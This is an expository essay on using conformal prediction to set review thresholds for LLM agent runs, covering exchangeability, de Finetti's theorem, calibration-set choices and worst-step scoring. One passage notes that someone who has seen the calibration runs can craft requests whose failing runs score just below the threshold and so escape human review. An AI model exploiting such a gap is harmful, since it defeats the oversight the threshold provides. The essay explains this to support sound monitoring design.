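# Exchangeable agent trajectories and whether calibration runs represent deployment

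## Agent runs, calibration and the guarantee at stake

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as looking things up or calling other software, and uses the results to choose its next action. Agents make mistakes, so a developer releasing one has to decide which of its runs can go straight to the user and which a person should check first. A common approach is to run the agent on a set of tasks in advance, check which runs went wrong, and use the results to choose a cut-off for later runs. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for choosing such cut-offs. Its guarantee requires no assumptions about how the agent works, but it does require the runs to be exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. Establishing whether a real agent's runs meet that condition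 is harder than proving the guarantee mathematically.

### A support agent and its runs

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent searches the shop's help pages and retrieves the refund policy, calls a refund tool with the order number and an amount, gets a confirmation, and writes back to the customer. The complete record of this one task is a trajectory, or run. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat such a record as one sequence, which in slightly simplified notation is

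$$\tau = (X, A_1, O_1, A_2, O_2, \dots, A_T, O_T, Y).$$

Here $X$ is the user's request, $A_j$ is the $j$-th action, $O_j$ is the observation it returns, and $Y$ is the final response. In the kettle case, $A_1$ is the search, $O_1$ the policy page, $A_2$ the refund call, $O_2$ the confirmation, and $Y$ the message to the customer. The number of steps $T$ varies from run to run. The kettle case takes two, while a dispute over three lost parcels might take fifteen.

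An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from the history so far. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) defines an agent as a policy and allows the environment's reply to each action to be random, so the same request can lead to different runs.

The whole record of a run is worth keeping because the final message can look fine even when an earlier step failed. Suppose the search brings up last year's policy page, which allowed refunds for 60 days, when the current one allows 30. The refund goes through, and the customer gets a polite, coherent message that shows no sign of the error. Opoku and Banahene express this as an identity in which the rate at which a system accepts bad runs equals the rate at which it accepts visibly bad answers plus the rate at which it accepts good-looking answers that rest on a failed earlier step. Checking only the final answer can bring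 the first of these two rates close to zero while leaving the second unchanged.

### What the calibration runs are for

Calibration runs are trajectories that the developer collects and labels before deployment in order to set a threshold. Deployment runs are the later trajectories to which the threshold applies. Every run of either kind gets a run score, a single number computed from the whole trajectory that is high when the run looks risky.

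There are many ways to score a run. Opoku and Banahene give each step $j$ a risk $S_j$ between 0 and 1 (one minus the retriever's confidence, say, or a flag for an invalid tool output) and combine the steps as $1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$. If the kettle run has risks of 0.20 for the search, 0.10 for the refund call and 0.05 for the written answer, its score is $1 - 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.316$. *ENCP* (2026), a method for agents that navigate by following language instructions, uses the largest step score instead, which here would be 0.20. Either method works, since both give one number per run regardless of its length.

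The label is a separate thing. A person, a reference answer or an automatic validator establishes afterwards whether the run failed, and the threshold then has to work on new runs for which nobody has that answer yet. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) is careful on this point. Its guarantee concerns whether the true label at every step lies in a predicted set, which nobody can observe while the agent is working. A deployed system therefore needs an escalation rule based on things it can observe, and the rate of escalation will generally differ from the rate of error. For the support agent the rule is simple enough: accept the run if its score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise send it to a person. (In practice the score has to be ready before the money moves, or the person can only clean up.)

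*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that uses human labels for only 50 to 100 questions. The model answers each question several times, and a person marks the most frequent answer right or wrong. The system's "reliability level" is the number of right answers divided by one more than the number of questions, and a developer can require a minimum level before release. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on a set of grade-school maths problems. However, those experiments used single questions with single answers, whereas an agent that spends money through a tool can fail in many more ways.

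"Calibration" also has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out as forecast. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* applies it to whole runs. For example, when an agent reports 80% confidence in a refund, about 80% of such refunds should be correct. As Lin and colleagues point out, a forecaster who always quotes the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good run from a bad one.

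A conformal threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so they don't need to be calibrated as probabilities. The kettle run's 0.316 need not mean a 31.6% chance of failure. Poor scores don't break the guarantee, but they make the threshold useless. If the scores were random noise, the promised share of runs would still fall below the threshold, but the runs left for the person to read would be a random selection.

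### Exchangeability

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the formal definition. Random items $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the positions $1, \dots, n$,

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \stackrel{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the sign $\stackrel{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same joint probability distribution. For agents, each $Z_i$ is a complete run. The definition then permits swapping Tuesday's kettle refund with Friday's parcel dispute. It does not involve shuffling the steps within either of them.

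The more familiar assumption in statistics is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every item comes from the same distribution and knowing some items does not help predict the others. I.i.d. items are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product of identical factors, and reordering the factors does not change the product. Exchangeable items are not always i.i.d., because they share one distribution but may be dependent.

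Drawing without replacement is the standard example of sampling that is exchangeable but not independent. If a shop has 1,000 archived runs and an engineer picks 100 at random, each pick changes what is left, so the picks are dependent, yet every order of the same 100 runs is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a two-item example. Applied to two agent runs, with 1 for failure and 0 for success, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. Swapping the runs leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the runs are exchangeable, and each fails with probability 1/2. But if the first fails, the second fails with probability only 1/4. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

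Exchangeable runs give exchangeable scores if the developer chooses the scoring rule beforehand and applies it to every run, as a short lemma in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows. If an engineer tunes the rule on the calibration runs, those runs will tend to score lower than fresh ones, and the threshold will be too low.

### Split conformal prediction

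Split conformal prediction is a version of the method that avoids this trap by splitting the data, using one part to build the score and the other to set the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a short recipe. Adapted to runs, with $\alpha$ as the error level the developer will tolerate, the recipe is as follows.

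1. Build the scoring rule on one set of runs, then leave it alone.
2. Apply it to $n$ further runs, the calibration runs.
3. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. Compare the score of each new run with the threshold.

If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the probability that the new run scores at or below the threshold, called the coverage, is at least $1-\alpha$.

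The proof works by counting ranks. If no two of the $n+1$ scores (the $n$ calibration scores and the new run's score) are equal, exchangeability makes every ordering of them equally likely. The new score therefore has probability $1/(n+1)$ of taking each rank, counted from the smallest. It lies below the $k$-th smallest calibration score exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores lie below it, so its rank must be $k$ or lower. That has probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ because of the rounding in step 3. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the agent.

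With 99 calibration runs and an error level of 10%, $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score. If there are no ties, the new run's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, and 90 of those ranks put it at or below the threshold, so coverage is exactly 90%.

*Conformal Koopman Certificates for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Consensus on Time-Evolving Graphs* (2026) also treats whole trajectories as its samples. With 200 of them at the same 10% level, it uses the 181st smallest score, because the 180th would give only 180/201, or 89.6%. With only eight runs, the formula calls for the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. The convention in that case, which *ENCP* also follows, is to set the threshold to infinity. Every run then passes, so the guarantee is true but useless.

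### Where the failure labels come in

Nothing so far has used the labels. The 10% in the example limits how many runs score above the threshold, and therefore how many a person has to read, but a run that scores below the threshold can still be a wrong refund.

Calibrating on failed runs alone is one way to limit the share of failures that go unreviewed. It is a special case of the class-by-class calibration that Angelopoulos and Bates describe. With 99 failed runs, the threshold is the 10th smallest of their scores, and every later run that scores at or above it goes to a person. By a rank argument, a future failure goes unreviewed with probability at most 10%, as long as future failures are exchangeable with those 99. If the agent fails on one task in twenty, collecting 99 failures takes about 2,000 labelled runs. Conformal risk control, an extension of the method that bounds the average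 of a loss, also uses the successful runs.

### One calibration set is not the average

Coverage of 90% is an average over random draws of both the new run and the calibration runs. If a thousand teams each collected 99 runs from the same source and set their own thresholds, their coverage would average 90%. But a developer has only one calibration set and one threshold, and the share of future runs at or below that threshold may be, for example, 93% or 86%.

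When the runs are independent and the scores continuous, the exact distribution of the realised coverage is known. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vladimir Vovk. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The realised coverage is then the 90th smallest of 99 uniform numbers, which has a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.90 and its variance is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2) = 0.09/101$, so its standard deviation is about 0.03.

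Under this distribution, about 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. The same figures apply to the share of failures caught when the developer calibrates on 99 failed runs. More data narrows the spread slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 runs, the realised coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 runs for most purposes. A developer who can't collect that many can aim for coverage above the target, as Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest. Taking the 94th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th cuts the chance of realised coverage below 90% from 46% to about 6%. For failed runs, the equivalent change is to take the 6th smallest score instead of the 10th, which leaves more runs for people to read.

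Exchangeability is enough to guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets. For the coverage realised with a particular calibration set, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume i.i.d. data, because the distribution of the calibration scores has to be close to the true distribution, and exchangeability alone doesn't ensure that. Suppose an archive holds exactly 100 runs with known, distinct scores, and an engineer draws 99 of them at random for calibration. The remaining run is covered with probability 90%, averaged over the draws. But once the 99 are known, so is the remaining run, and its coverage is either 0 or 1.

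Using such a threshold on an agent raises the questions of which dependencies are allowed and whether future runs will resemble the sample. In the refund run, the payment depends on the page the search returned, and the message depends on the payment. Two different customers' runs may also depend on each other if both draw on the same outdated page. Opoku and Banahene concede that exchangeability is often too strong an assumption for real agents, since document collections, tools and users' questions all change. Probability forecasts face the same difficulty. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether a predictor of agent success, trained on recorded runs, stays calibrated on a different agent system.

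## What it means to judge complete trajectories exchangeable

An engineer lists 100 runs of the refund agent, with the 99 calibration runs first and the next customer's run last. Judging the runs exchangeable means judging that their positions in the list carry no information about how they go. If someone shuffled the records and hid their dates, a reader would have a 1 in 100 chance of picking out the run from after release, however carefully she studied them. The engineer knows which run came last, but she has to believe that this is irrelevant to how the run goes.

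Exchangeable runs can differ. Some customers may want a simple refund while others dispute three lost parcels, as long as the hard cases are equally likely to appear in any position. The statistician Bernardo describes exchangeability as the precise sense in which observations must be "similar" to support a prediction.

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, treat all statistical inference as a step from a sample to a new individual. In a 1979 report with the same title, they point out that exchangeability is always relative to a named quantity, so units may be exchangeable in one quantity but not in another. This distinction helps with agent runs because a time stamp in the record would reveal a run's position in the sequence. A conformal threshold requires only the scores to be exchangeable (jointly with the labels, if it uses them), so a time stamp is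 not in itself a problem if the scoring rule ignores it.

### De Finetti's theorem and its finite version

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what exchangeability implies for a sequence that could go on forever. Write 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If the infinite sequence is exchangeable, then there is a probability distribution $\mu$ over failure rates such that any particular pattern of $n$ outcomes with $k$ failures has probability

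$$P(Z_1 = z_1, \dots, Z_n = z_n) = \int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{n-k} \, d\mu(p).$$

The formula describes first drawing an unobserved failure rate $p$ from $\mu$, then letting each run fail independently with probability $p$. Later mathematicians extended the theorem from yes-or-no outcomes to general ones, so for whole trajectories the unknown $p$ becomes an unknown distribution that all the runs share.

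Suppose the refund agent either reads the current policy and fails on 5% of runs, or reads an outdated copy and fails on 25%. The engineer doesn't know which it reads and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, so her probability that the first run fails is 15%. If it does fail, her probability that the second run fails rises to $0.0325/0.15$, or about 22%, because the failure is evidence for the outdated copy. She therefore judges the runs to be dependent, although their order still doesn't affect her probabilities.

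The theorem also extends the Beta distribution of realised coverage to an endless exchangeable stream with continuous scores, because the runs are i.i.d. once the common distribution is fixed. Realised coverage here means the long-run share of later runs that score at or below the threshold. The Beta distribution did not apply to the archive of exactly 100 runs because that sequence was finite.

In a finite exchangeable sequence, one failure can make the next less likely, which de Finetti's formula rules out. Suppose an urn holds five finished runs, two of them failures, and we draw without replacement. The second draw is a failure with probability 2/5 if nobody has looked at the first, and with probability 1/4 if the first was a failure.

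The two runs in the earlier example, whose outcomes matched with probability 1/4, can't even be part of an exchangeable sequence of three. Among any three runs, at least two must have the same outcome. But if each of the three pairs matched with probability 1/4, the probability of at least one match would be at most 3/4, not 1.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded how far a finite exchangeable sequence can differ from de Finetti's formula in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They compare the distribution of the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable items, each with $c$ possible values, with the closest mixture of i.i.d. sequences. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event, is at most $2ck/n$. If the number of possible values is infinite, the bound is $k(k-1)/n$.

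Their main tool is a comparison between drawing with and without replacement. Draws with replacement from a known urn are i.i.d., and the two methods differ only when an item is drawn twice. With $k$ draws from $n$ items, the probability of a repeat is at most $k(k-1)/(2n)$, which is small when $k^2$ is much smaller than $n$.

For ten pass-or-fail labels from an archive of 1,000 runs, the bound is $2 \times 2 \times 10/1000 = 0.04$, so treating the labels as i.i.d. given an unknown failure rate is a good approximation. For 100 labels from the same archive, the bound is 0.4, which is too loose to be very useful. With an archive of 100,000 runs, the bound for 100 labels falls to 0.004. Split conformal prediction does not need this approximation, because its rank argument is exact for finite sequences.

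### Whose symmetry is it?

De Finetti held that probability is a person's degree of belief, and wrote that "probability does not exist", so he did not think of the failure rate $p$ as a property of the agent. On this reading, exchangeability describes the engineer's opinion. Her opinion is exchangeable if she would give the same odds on a sequence of outcomes whatever their order, and by the theorem she should then reason as if there were an unknown rate. Lindley and Novick follow him and attach every probability to a person they call "You".

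On the sampling reading, the symmetry comes from a procedure. The engineer lists the finished runs and uses a random number generator to choose which ones to use for calibration. This makes every assignment equally likely, whatever her opinions about the runs. Mouzouni takes this view in proving that coverage holds however biased an agent is. The proof treats exchangeability as a property of the process that generated the data, and the agent matters only through its scores.

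A random draw justifies a claim about frequencies. If the engineer repeated the draw many times, at least 90% of the runs she tested would score at or below the threshold. An auditor who distrusts her can check the procedure. But the claim only covers runs that could have been drawn, which excludes next month's runs because they don't exist yet.

The subjective reading does cover next month's runs. If the engineer's opinion about past and future runs is exchangeable, she must assign a probability of at least 90% to the next run scoring below the threshold. But a customer or regulator who knows different things need not share that probability, and she could hold it sincerely and then see half of next month's runs score above the threshold. In practice a developer usually needs both readings, because a random draw connects the calibration runs only to the population they came from, and connecting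 that population to future runs takes a judgement.

### What the developer knows

The judgement can change while the runs stay the same. Suppose the engineer knows that one of two runs used a new refund tool, which fails 30% of the time, while the other used the old tool, which fails 10% of the time. A coin decided which run got which tool, and she hasn't seen the result. For her, the probability that only the first run fails is

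$$\tfrac12 (0.3 \times 0.9) + \tfrac12 (0.1 \times 0.7) = 0.17,$$

and the probability that only the second fails is also 0.17. The runs are exchangeable. Then a colleague tells her that the second run had the new tool. Now the probability that only the first fails is $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, and the probability that only the second fails is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so the runs are no longer exchangeable for her. As Lindley and Novick observe, a single unit can't disturb a long-run frequency, but it can destroy exchangeability.

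Statisticians have argued about how much knowledge of this sort should count. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) recalls a dispute from 1972, when Oscar Kempthorne questioned whether an exchangeable prior was realistic for schools, given records showing that schools differ widely. Exchangeability allows schools to differ, but Kempthorne's point was that the records show which schools differ and how. An engineer whose logs show that disputes fail more often than refunds is in the same position. She can call a run exchangeable with the rest only until she reads the request and learns its type.

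This difficulty is an instance of the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the classes have different frequencies. The kettle refund is a refund, a complaint about damaged goods, a run that used the search tool and a run that started on a Friday evening. If failures are rare among refunds and common on Friday evenings, it is unclear what probability of failure to assign to this run. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for every leading interpretation of probability, so an engineer still faces it if she treats her probabilities as opinions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief.

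Lindley and Novick quote a partial answer from the statistician Ronald Fisher. He held that a probability statement must refer to a well-defined population in which the speaker cannot pick out any subgroup with a different frequency, though he accepted that such subgroups always exist. For agent runs, the standard therefore depends on who is judging. A developer with full logs can recognise subgroups that an outside auditor cannot, so a sample that looks exchangeable to the auditor may not look exchangeable to the developer.

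How the runs came to have a tool also matters. Lindley and Novick give an example with 80 patients, 40 treated and 40 untreated. Half of the treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated. Yet within each sex, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher for untreated patients. The doctor had given the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often with or without it. We would therefore be wrong to expect a 50% recovery rate if we treated a new patient chosen without regard to sex.

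A team that tests a new refund tool on its simplest requests is in the same position as the doctor. The pilot runs will look good, but a run on a request that arrives after the full release isn't exchangeable with them, even though both use the same tool. The team needs to compare that run with pilot runs on requests of similar difficulty.

However, splitting the data isn't always right. Lindley and Novick reuse the same numbers for a plant, replacing treatment with white or black variety, recovery with high yield, and sex with tall or short growth. Now it seems better to plant the white variety, which has the higher yield overall, although it does worse among both tall and short plants. They explain the difference between the two cases through exchangeability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) argues instead, in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, that causal knowledge guided their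 judgements all along, since treatment can't change a patient's sex but the variety does affect how tall a plant grows. He adds that Lindley later regretted choosing exchangeability over causal language.

Pearl seems right that the numbers alone can't show which comparison is right, because they are the same in both stories. For a new search tool, the difficulty of the request corresponds to sex, because it exists before the tool runs. The number of steps in the run is more like plant height, because a better tool may shorten the run. An engineer who judges exchangeability from a table of failure rates, without asking what produced them, can make the wrong comparison.

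### Exchangeability among runs of the same type

De Finetti's own way of handling known differences was partial exchangeability. The engineer gives every run a type and judges that order carries no information among runs of the same type. She may then swap two refunds, or two disputes, but not a refund with a dispute. With an unlimited supply of both types, the theorem has a version with two unknown failure rates. A pattern with $k_1$ failures among $n_1$ refunds and $k_2$ failures among $n_2$ disputes has probability

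$$\iint p_1^{k_1}(1-p_1)^{n_1-k_1} \, p_2^{k_2}(1-p_2)^{n_2-k_2} \, d\mu(p_1, p_2).$$

The two rates can be related under $\mu$, so a run of bad refunds may raise the engineer's expectation of bad disputes. Fortini and Petrone review both partial and full exchangeability as a basis for Bayesian prediction.

Complete runs can be fully exchangeable even when they include several types. If refunds and disputes arrive in random order and in a stable mix, the type is just one more feature of each run. Exchangeability fails when the mix changes. Suppose a threshold covers 95% of refunds and 45% of disputes. With one dispute in ten runs, overall coverage is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 45\% = 90\%$, which is the target. If four runs in ten are disputes after Christmas, overall coverage drops to 75%, even though coverage within each type is unchanged.

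Separate thresholds for the two types would avoid this drop but require more calibration runs. At an error level of 10%, a type needs at least nine calibration runs before the formula gives a finite threshold, and with exactly nine the threshold is the largest of their scores. Five kinds of request, four sets of tools and three languages make 60 types, so the minimum is 540 labelled runs, nine for each type, even though the types are unlikely to be equally common.

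The engineer must also know a run's type in time to use it. Christensen notes of the plant example that a grower who finds that a plant is short can't go back and sow a different seed, so predictive choices can only depend on what is known when they are made. When the agent finishes, the engineer knows the language of the request but not whether the run failed, and so can't set one threshold for failures and another for successes.

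She can still calibrate a single threshold on failed runs and apply it to every run, which requires a weaker judgement. Lindley and Novick describe 100 patients classified by disease and by test result. If a new patient is exchangeable with them in both respects, a positive test means a 40% probability of disease. If the new patient is exchangeable only in the test result given the disease, the test's detection rate still applies but the 40% does not. Similarly, a threshold calibrated on 99 failures can still catch 90% of failures after the failure rate doubles, as long as the new failures have scores like the old ones.

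No one can know that a list of types is complete. A perfect reference class could not be divided further into groups with different rates. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that nobody can find or verify such a class with finite data and computation, because the condition covers every possible way of dividing the data. The engineer therefore has to stop dividing at some point, and her reasons for stopping there are part of the judgement.

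### Four ways to collect calibration runs

Mouzouni lists situations in which exchangeability holds and others in which it fails. The list concerns single questions and answers, but most of it also applies to agent runs, although the tools add some complications.

A developer can randomly split one benchmark of 1,000 tasks, using half for calibration and the rest to test the threshold. Mouzouni notes that random subsampling makes the two halves exchangeable regardless of how the tasks were collected. For trajectories, the developer has to randomise the runs as well as the tasks. If the agent works through the calibration half on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, when the refund tool is down, the requests are exchangeable but the runs aren't. The developer can avoid this by running all 1,000 tasks first and then randomly splitting the finished records. The result is then exact for the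 benchmark, but it doesn't cover customers who had no chance of being included in it.

**A hand-picked hard set.** The developer chooses tasks that gave the agent trouble. This is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to set a threshold for other tasks. Mouzouni lists curated benchmarks as a violation of exchangeability, since they may differ systematically from the cases the threshold will be applied to. Calibrating on hard tasks often makes the threshold too lenient, because these tasks tend to produce high risk scores, which raise the threshold and let more runs through without review. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7 on the hard set but would have been 0.4 on ordinary traffic, every ordinary run scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 goes to the customer unreviewed. Calibrating only on failures doesn't remove the problem, because ordinary failures may be less obvious and score lower than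 failures on hard tasks.

**Last month's traffic** is the most natural choice for an agent already in use, because it consists of real customers' requests. A random sample of last month's runs is exchangeable with the rest of that month's runs, but the sampling doesn't make it exchangeable with next month's. Mouzouni notes that updating the agent can break exchangeability, and recommends calibrating again on fresh data from the new version. Customers, help pages and tools can also change while the agent stays the same. A shop could avoid relying on judgement here by holding back payments until it had collected the whole month's runs, labelled a random 200 of them, and applied the resulting threshold to the rest. Few customers would accept that delay, so most developers will have to argue that next month resembles last month.

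**Requests written after seeing the calibration set** break exchangeability by design, as Mouzouni says of adversarial test queries, which the paper leaves outside its threat model. The conformal proof relies on the new score being equally likely to take each of 100 ranks. Someone who has seen the 99 calibration runs can look for a request that puts the new score at a rank of their choice. A fraudster would look for one whose run fails but still scores just below the threshold. This can also happen without bad intent, as when a tester notices that no calibration run involves a foreign currency and writes ten requests that do. Those requests are worth having, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to them because the tester chose them based on the calibration runs.

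### Does the assumption beg the question?

David Hume asked what entitles anyone to infer the future from the past, and a judgement of exchangeability that includes deployment runs seems to take the answer for granted. The engineer wants to know whether the agent will behave after release as it did before. She assumes that it makes no difference whether a run comes before or after release, then uses the ranks of the scores to conclude that at least 90% of later scores should fall below the threshold. A sceptic can fairly accept the arithmetic and still question her assumption.

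The usual reply is that any method of drawing conclusions about unobserved runs from observed ones needs an assumption, and that this one is at least stated explicitly. I.i.d. sampling is a stronger assumption, and people who simply report that the agent passed its tests rely on a similar one without stating it. Because exchangeability has a definition, people can argue about whether it holds in a given case, and statistical tests can sometimes find evidence against it.

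Stating an assumption explicitly doesn't make it more likely to be true, though, whether the assumption is that runs are i.i.d. or only exchangeable. The reply also works better for some people than for others, because disputing the assumption takes information. A colleague who knows that the shop will change its payment provider in June has a specific reason to reject the judgement for July's runs, and the engineer can respond by collecting new runs. An outside auditor who sees only 99 scores and a threshold can't raise that objection, even if the same change is coming.

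## Why steps inside a run may depend on each other

The steps of a refund run depend on one another, so if the search goes wrong, the payment and the message probably will too. The steps are therefore not exchangeable, but the method only requires complete runs to be exchangeable, and its proof makes no assumption about what happens inside a run.

### From exchangeable runs to exchangeable scores

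Suppose a developer has fixed a rule $\varphi$ that turns a complete run into a number. She applies it to the $n$ calibration runs and to the next run. Whether she reorders the runs and then scores them, or scores them and then reorders the scores, she gets the same list. Exchangeability means that the reordered runs have the same joint distribution as the original ones, and applying the same rule to both preserves that equality. So for every permutation $\sigma$,

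$$(\varphi(Z_{\sigma(1)}), \dots, \varphi(Z_{\sigma(n+1)})) \stackrel{d}{=} (\varphi(Z_1), \dots, \varphi(Z_{n+1})),$$

and the scores are exchangeable. The rank argument behind split conformal prediction needs nothing more.

Exchangeability is assumed between whole runs, so the steps inside a single $Z_i$ may depend on each other. The agent may choose its fifth tool call because of what the fourth returned, and an outdated page may spoil every later step. Runs may also differ in length, since $\varphi$ gives one number for each. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (Pang and Margellos, 2025) makes the same assumption for predicted paths, such as the path of an obstacle that a vehicle has to avoid. It requires whole trajectories to be exchangeable and lets the errors at different times correlate.

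### What has to stay fixed

The argument uses one rule for every run, so the developer has to settle on the agent, the scoring rule and the labelling rule before calibration.

A fixed agent can still behave randomly, because the randomness is part of each run. But the model, its instructions, its tools and the way it chooses actions must stay the same. If the developer reads the calibration runs and rewrites the instructions to prevent the failures she found, later runs come from a different agent. She also shouldn't calibrate on tasks she used to train the agent or tune its instructions, because the agent will tend to do better on those than on new ones. Pang and Margellos exclude a prediction model's training data from calibration for the same reason.

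The scoring rule can have fitted parameters if the developer fits them on separate runs, as in split conformal prediction. One version of *ENCP* learns step weights this way. At a 90% target, learning the weights made the sets of possible actions larger for all four agents tested, without consistently increasing coverage. The version with no fitted parameters did about as well and could use every calibration run to set the threshold.

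The labeling standard also needs to stay constant. If, halfway through the list, reviewers start counting a missing apology as a failure, a run's label depends on its position. When a model does the checking, Opoku and Banahene specify a "frozen verifier", one that nobody updates. A reviewer who consistently misses one failure in ten still leaves the runs exchangeable, but the guarantee then applies to the failures she records, and the true failure rate will be higher.

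### Covering every step with one number

The choice of $\varphi$ determines what the guarantee means. *ENCP* shows how one number can cover all the steps of a run at once. Its agent moves through scanned buildings, and at each step it either goes to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. The method gives the agent a set of plausible actions at each step, and the agent can ask for help when the set is large. The set is meant to contain the correct action at every step of the route.

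In the simplest version, an action to which the agent gives probability $p(a)$ has the score

$$s(a) = \frac{1 - p(a)}{2 - p_{\max}},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the agent's favourite action at that step. The run score is the score of the correct action at the worst step. Suppose a route has three steps, at which the correct action has probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the favourite action has probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The step scores are 0.09, 0.29 and 0.47, so the run score is 0.47.

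On a new route the agent doesn't know the correct actions, so it can't compute this number, but it doesn't have to. At each step it lists every action that scores at or below the threshold $\hat q$. With a threshold of 0.5, that means actions with a probability of at least 0.45 at the first step and at least 0.25 at the third, where the agent is less sure of itself. The worst step scores at or below $\hat q$ exactly when all the steps do:

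$$\max_t s_t \le \hat q \iff s_t \le \hat q \text{ for every } t.$$

The left side has probability at least $1-\alpha$ by the usual rank argument, so the right side has too.

Using the maximum avoids two problems with the more obvious way to cover all the steps, which is to divide the permitted error among them. For ten steps and a total error of 10%, each step gets 1%, and a finite threshold at that level requires at least 99 calibration runs. The developer would also have to know the number of steps in advance.

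The idea came from robotics. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions by choosing from a list of options. Calibrating on single steps wouldn't work, because the robot's actions affect the situations it meets later. They therefore scored each sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. Because the robot encounters steps one at a time, they proved that applying the calibrated threshold separately at each step gives the same result as applying it to the whole sequence.

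In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The target was a 75% success rate. Over 50 trials, the plans were right 76% of the time and the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. The calibration sequences assumed that every earlier action had been correct, which matters once people start correcting the agent. *ENCP* extends the approach to runs of different lengths and to lists of actions that change from step to step.

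Using the worst step means that one difficult decision sets the score for the entire run. If most routes contain a confusing junction, the threshold has to be loose enough for junctions, and the agent applies it in straight corridors as well. Pang and Margellos reduce this excess looseness by subtracting an allowance from the error at each step before taking the maximum, with larger allowances for steps where large errors are normal. In four case studies, their regions were 14% to 17% smaller than those of the best earlier method. However, they set allowances by step number, up to a fixed last step. An agent's fifth step may be a search in one run and a payment in another, so an allowance would probably have to depend on the kind of step instead.

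### What goes wrong with pooled steps

Pooling the steps from a few runs into one calibration list can make coverage lower than intended, because steps in the same run may have related scores. Suppose a developer has five runs of twenty steps each, which gives 100 step scores. For 90% coverage, the recipe sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score. If difficulty depends only on the building, so that all twenty steps in a run have the same score, the threshold is the score of the hardest run. A sixth run is harder than all five with probability 1/6, so coverage is 83% instead of 90%. The 100 scores provide only as much information as five runs, which are too few for a finite threshold at 90% coverage.

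Collecting more runs fixes that problem, but long runs still contribute more steps to the list than short ones. If half the runs have eighteen easy steps each and the other half have two hard ones each, 90% of all steps are easy. A threshold just above the easy scores then covers 90% of the steps but misses every step in half the runs. Even if each step were covered with probability 90%, a run of ten independent steps would have all its steps covered only 35% of the time.

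*ENCP* compares pooled steps with the worst-step method in six combinations of four navigation agents and two sets of instructions, R2R and REVERIE. For the DUET agent on R2R, pooled calibration with the simplest score covered 85.4% of steps when the target was 90%, 72.9% when it was 80%, and 60.8% when it was 70%. In the paper's results, pooling met all the targets for the HAMT agent on REVERIE, although the text states that pooling fell short in every case.

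These figures overstate the harm done by pooling. The thresholds came from buildings the agents had seen in training, but the tests took place in buildings they hadn't, so the shortfall combines the effects of pooling and of moving to new buildings. The worst-step method met the targets for average step coverage in the same tests, but partly because it was more cautious and produced larger sets. For DUET at the 90% target, its coverage was 96.5% with an average of 6.7 actions per set, compared with 2.6 for pooling.

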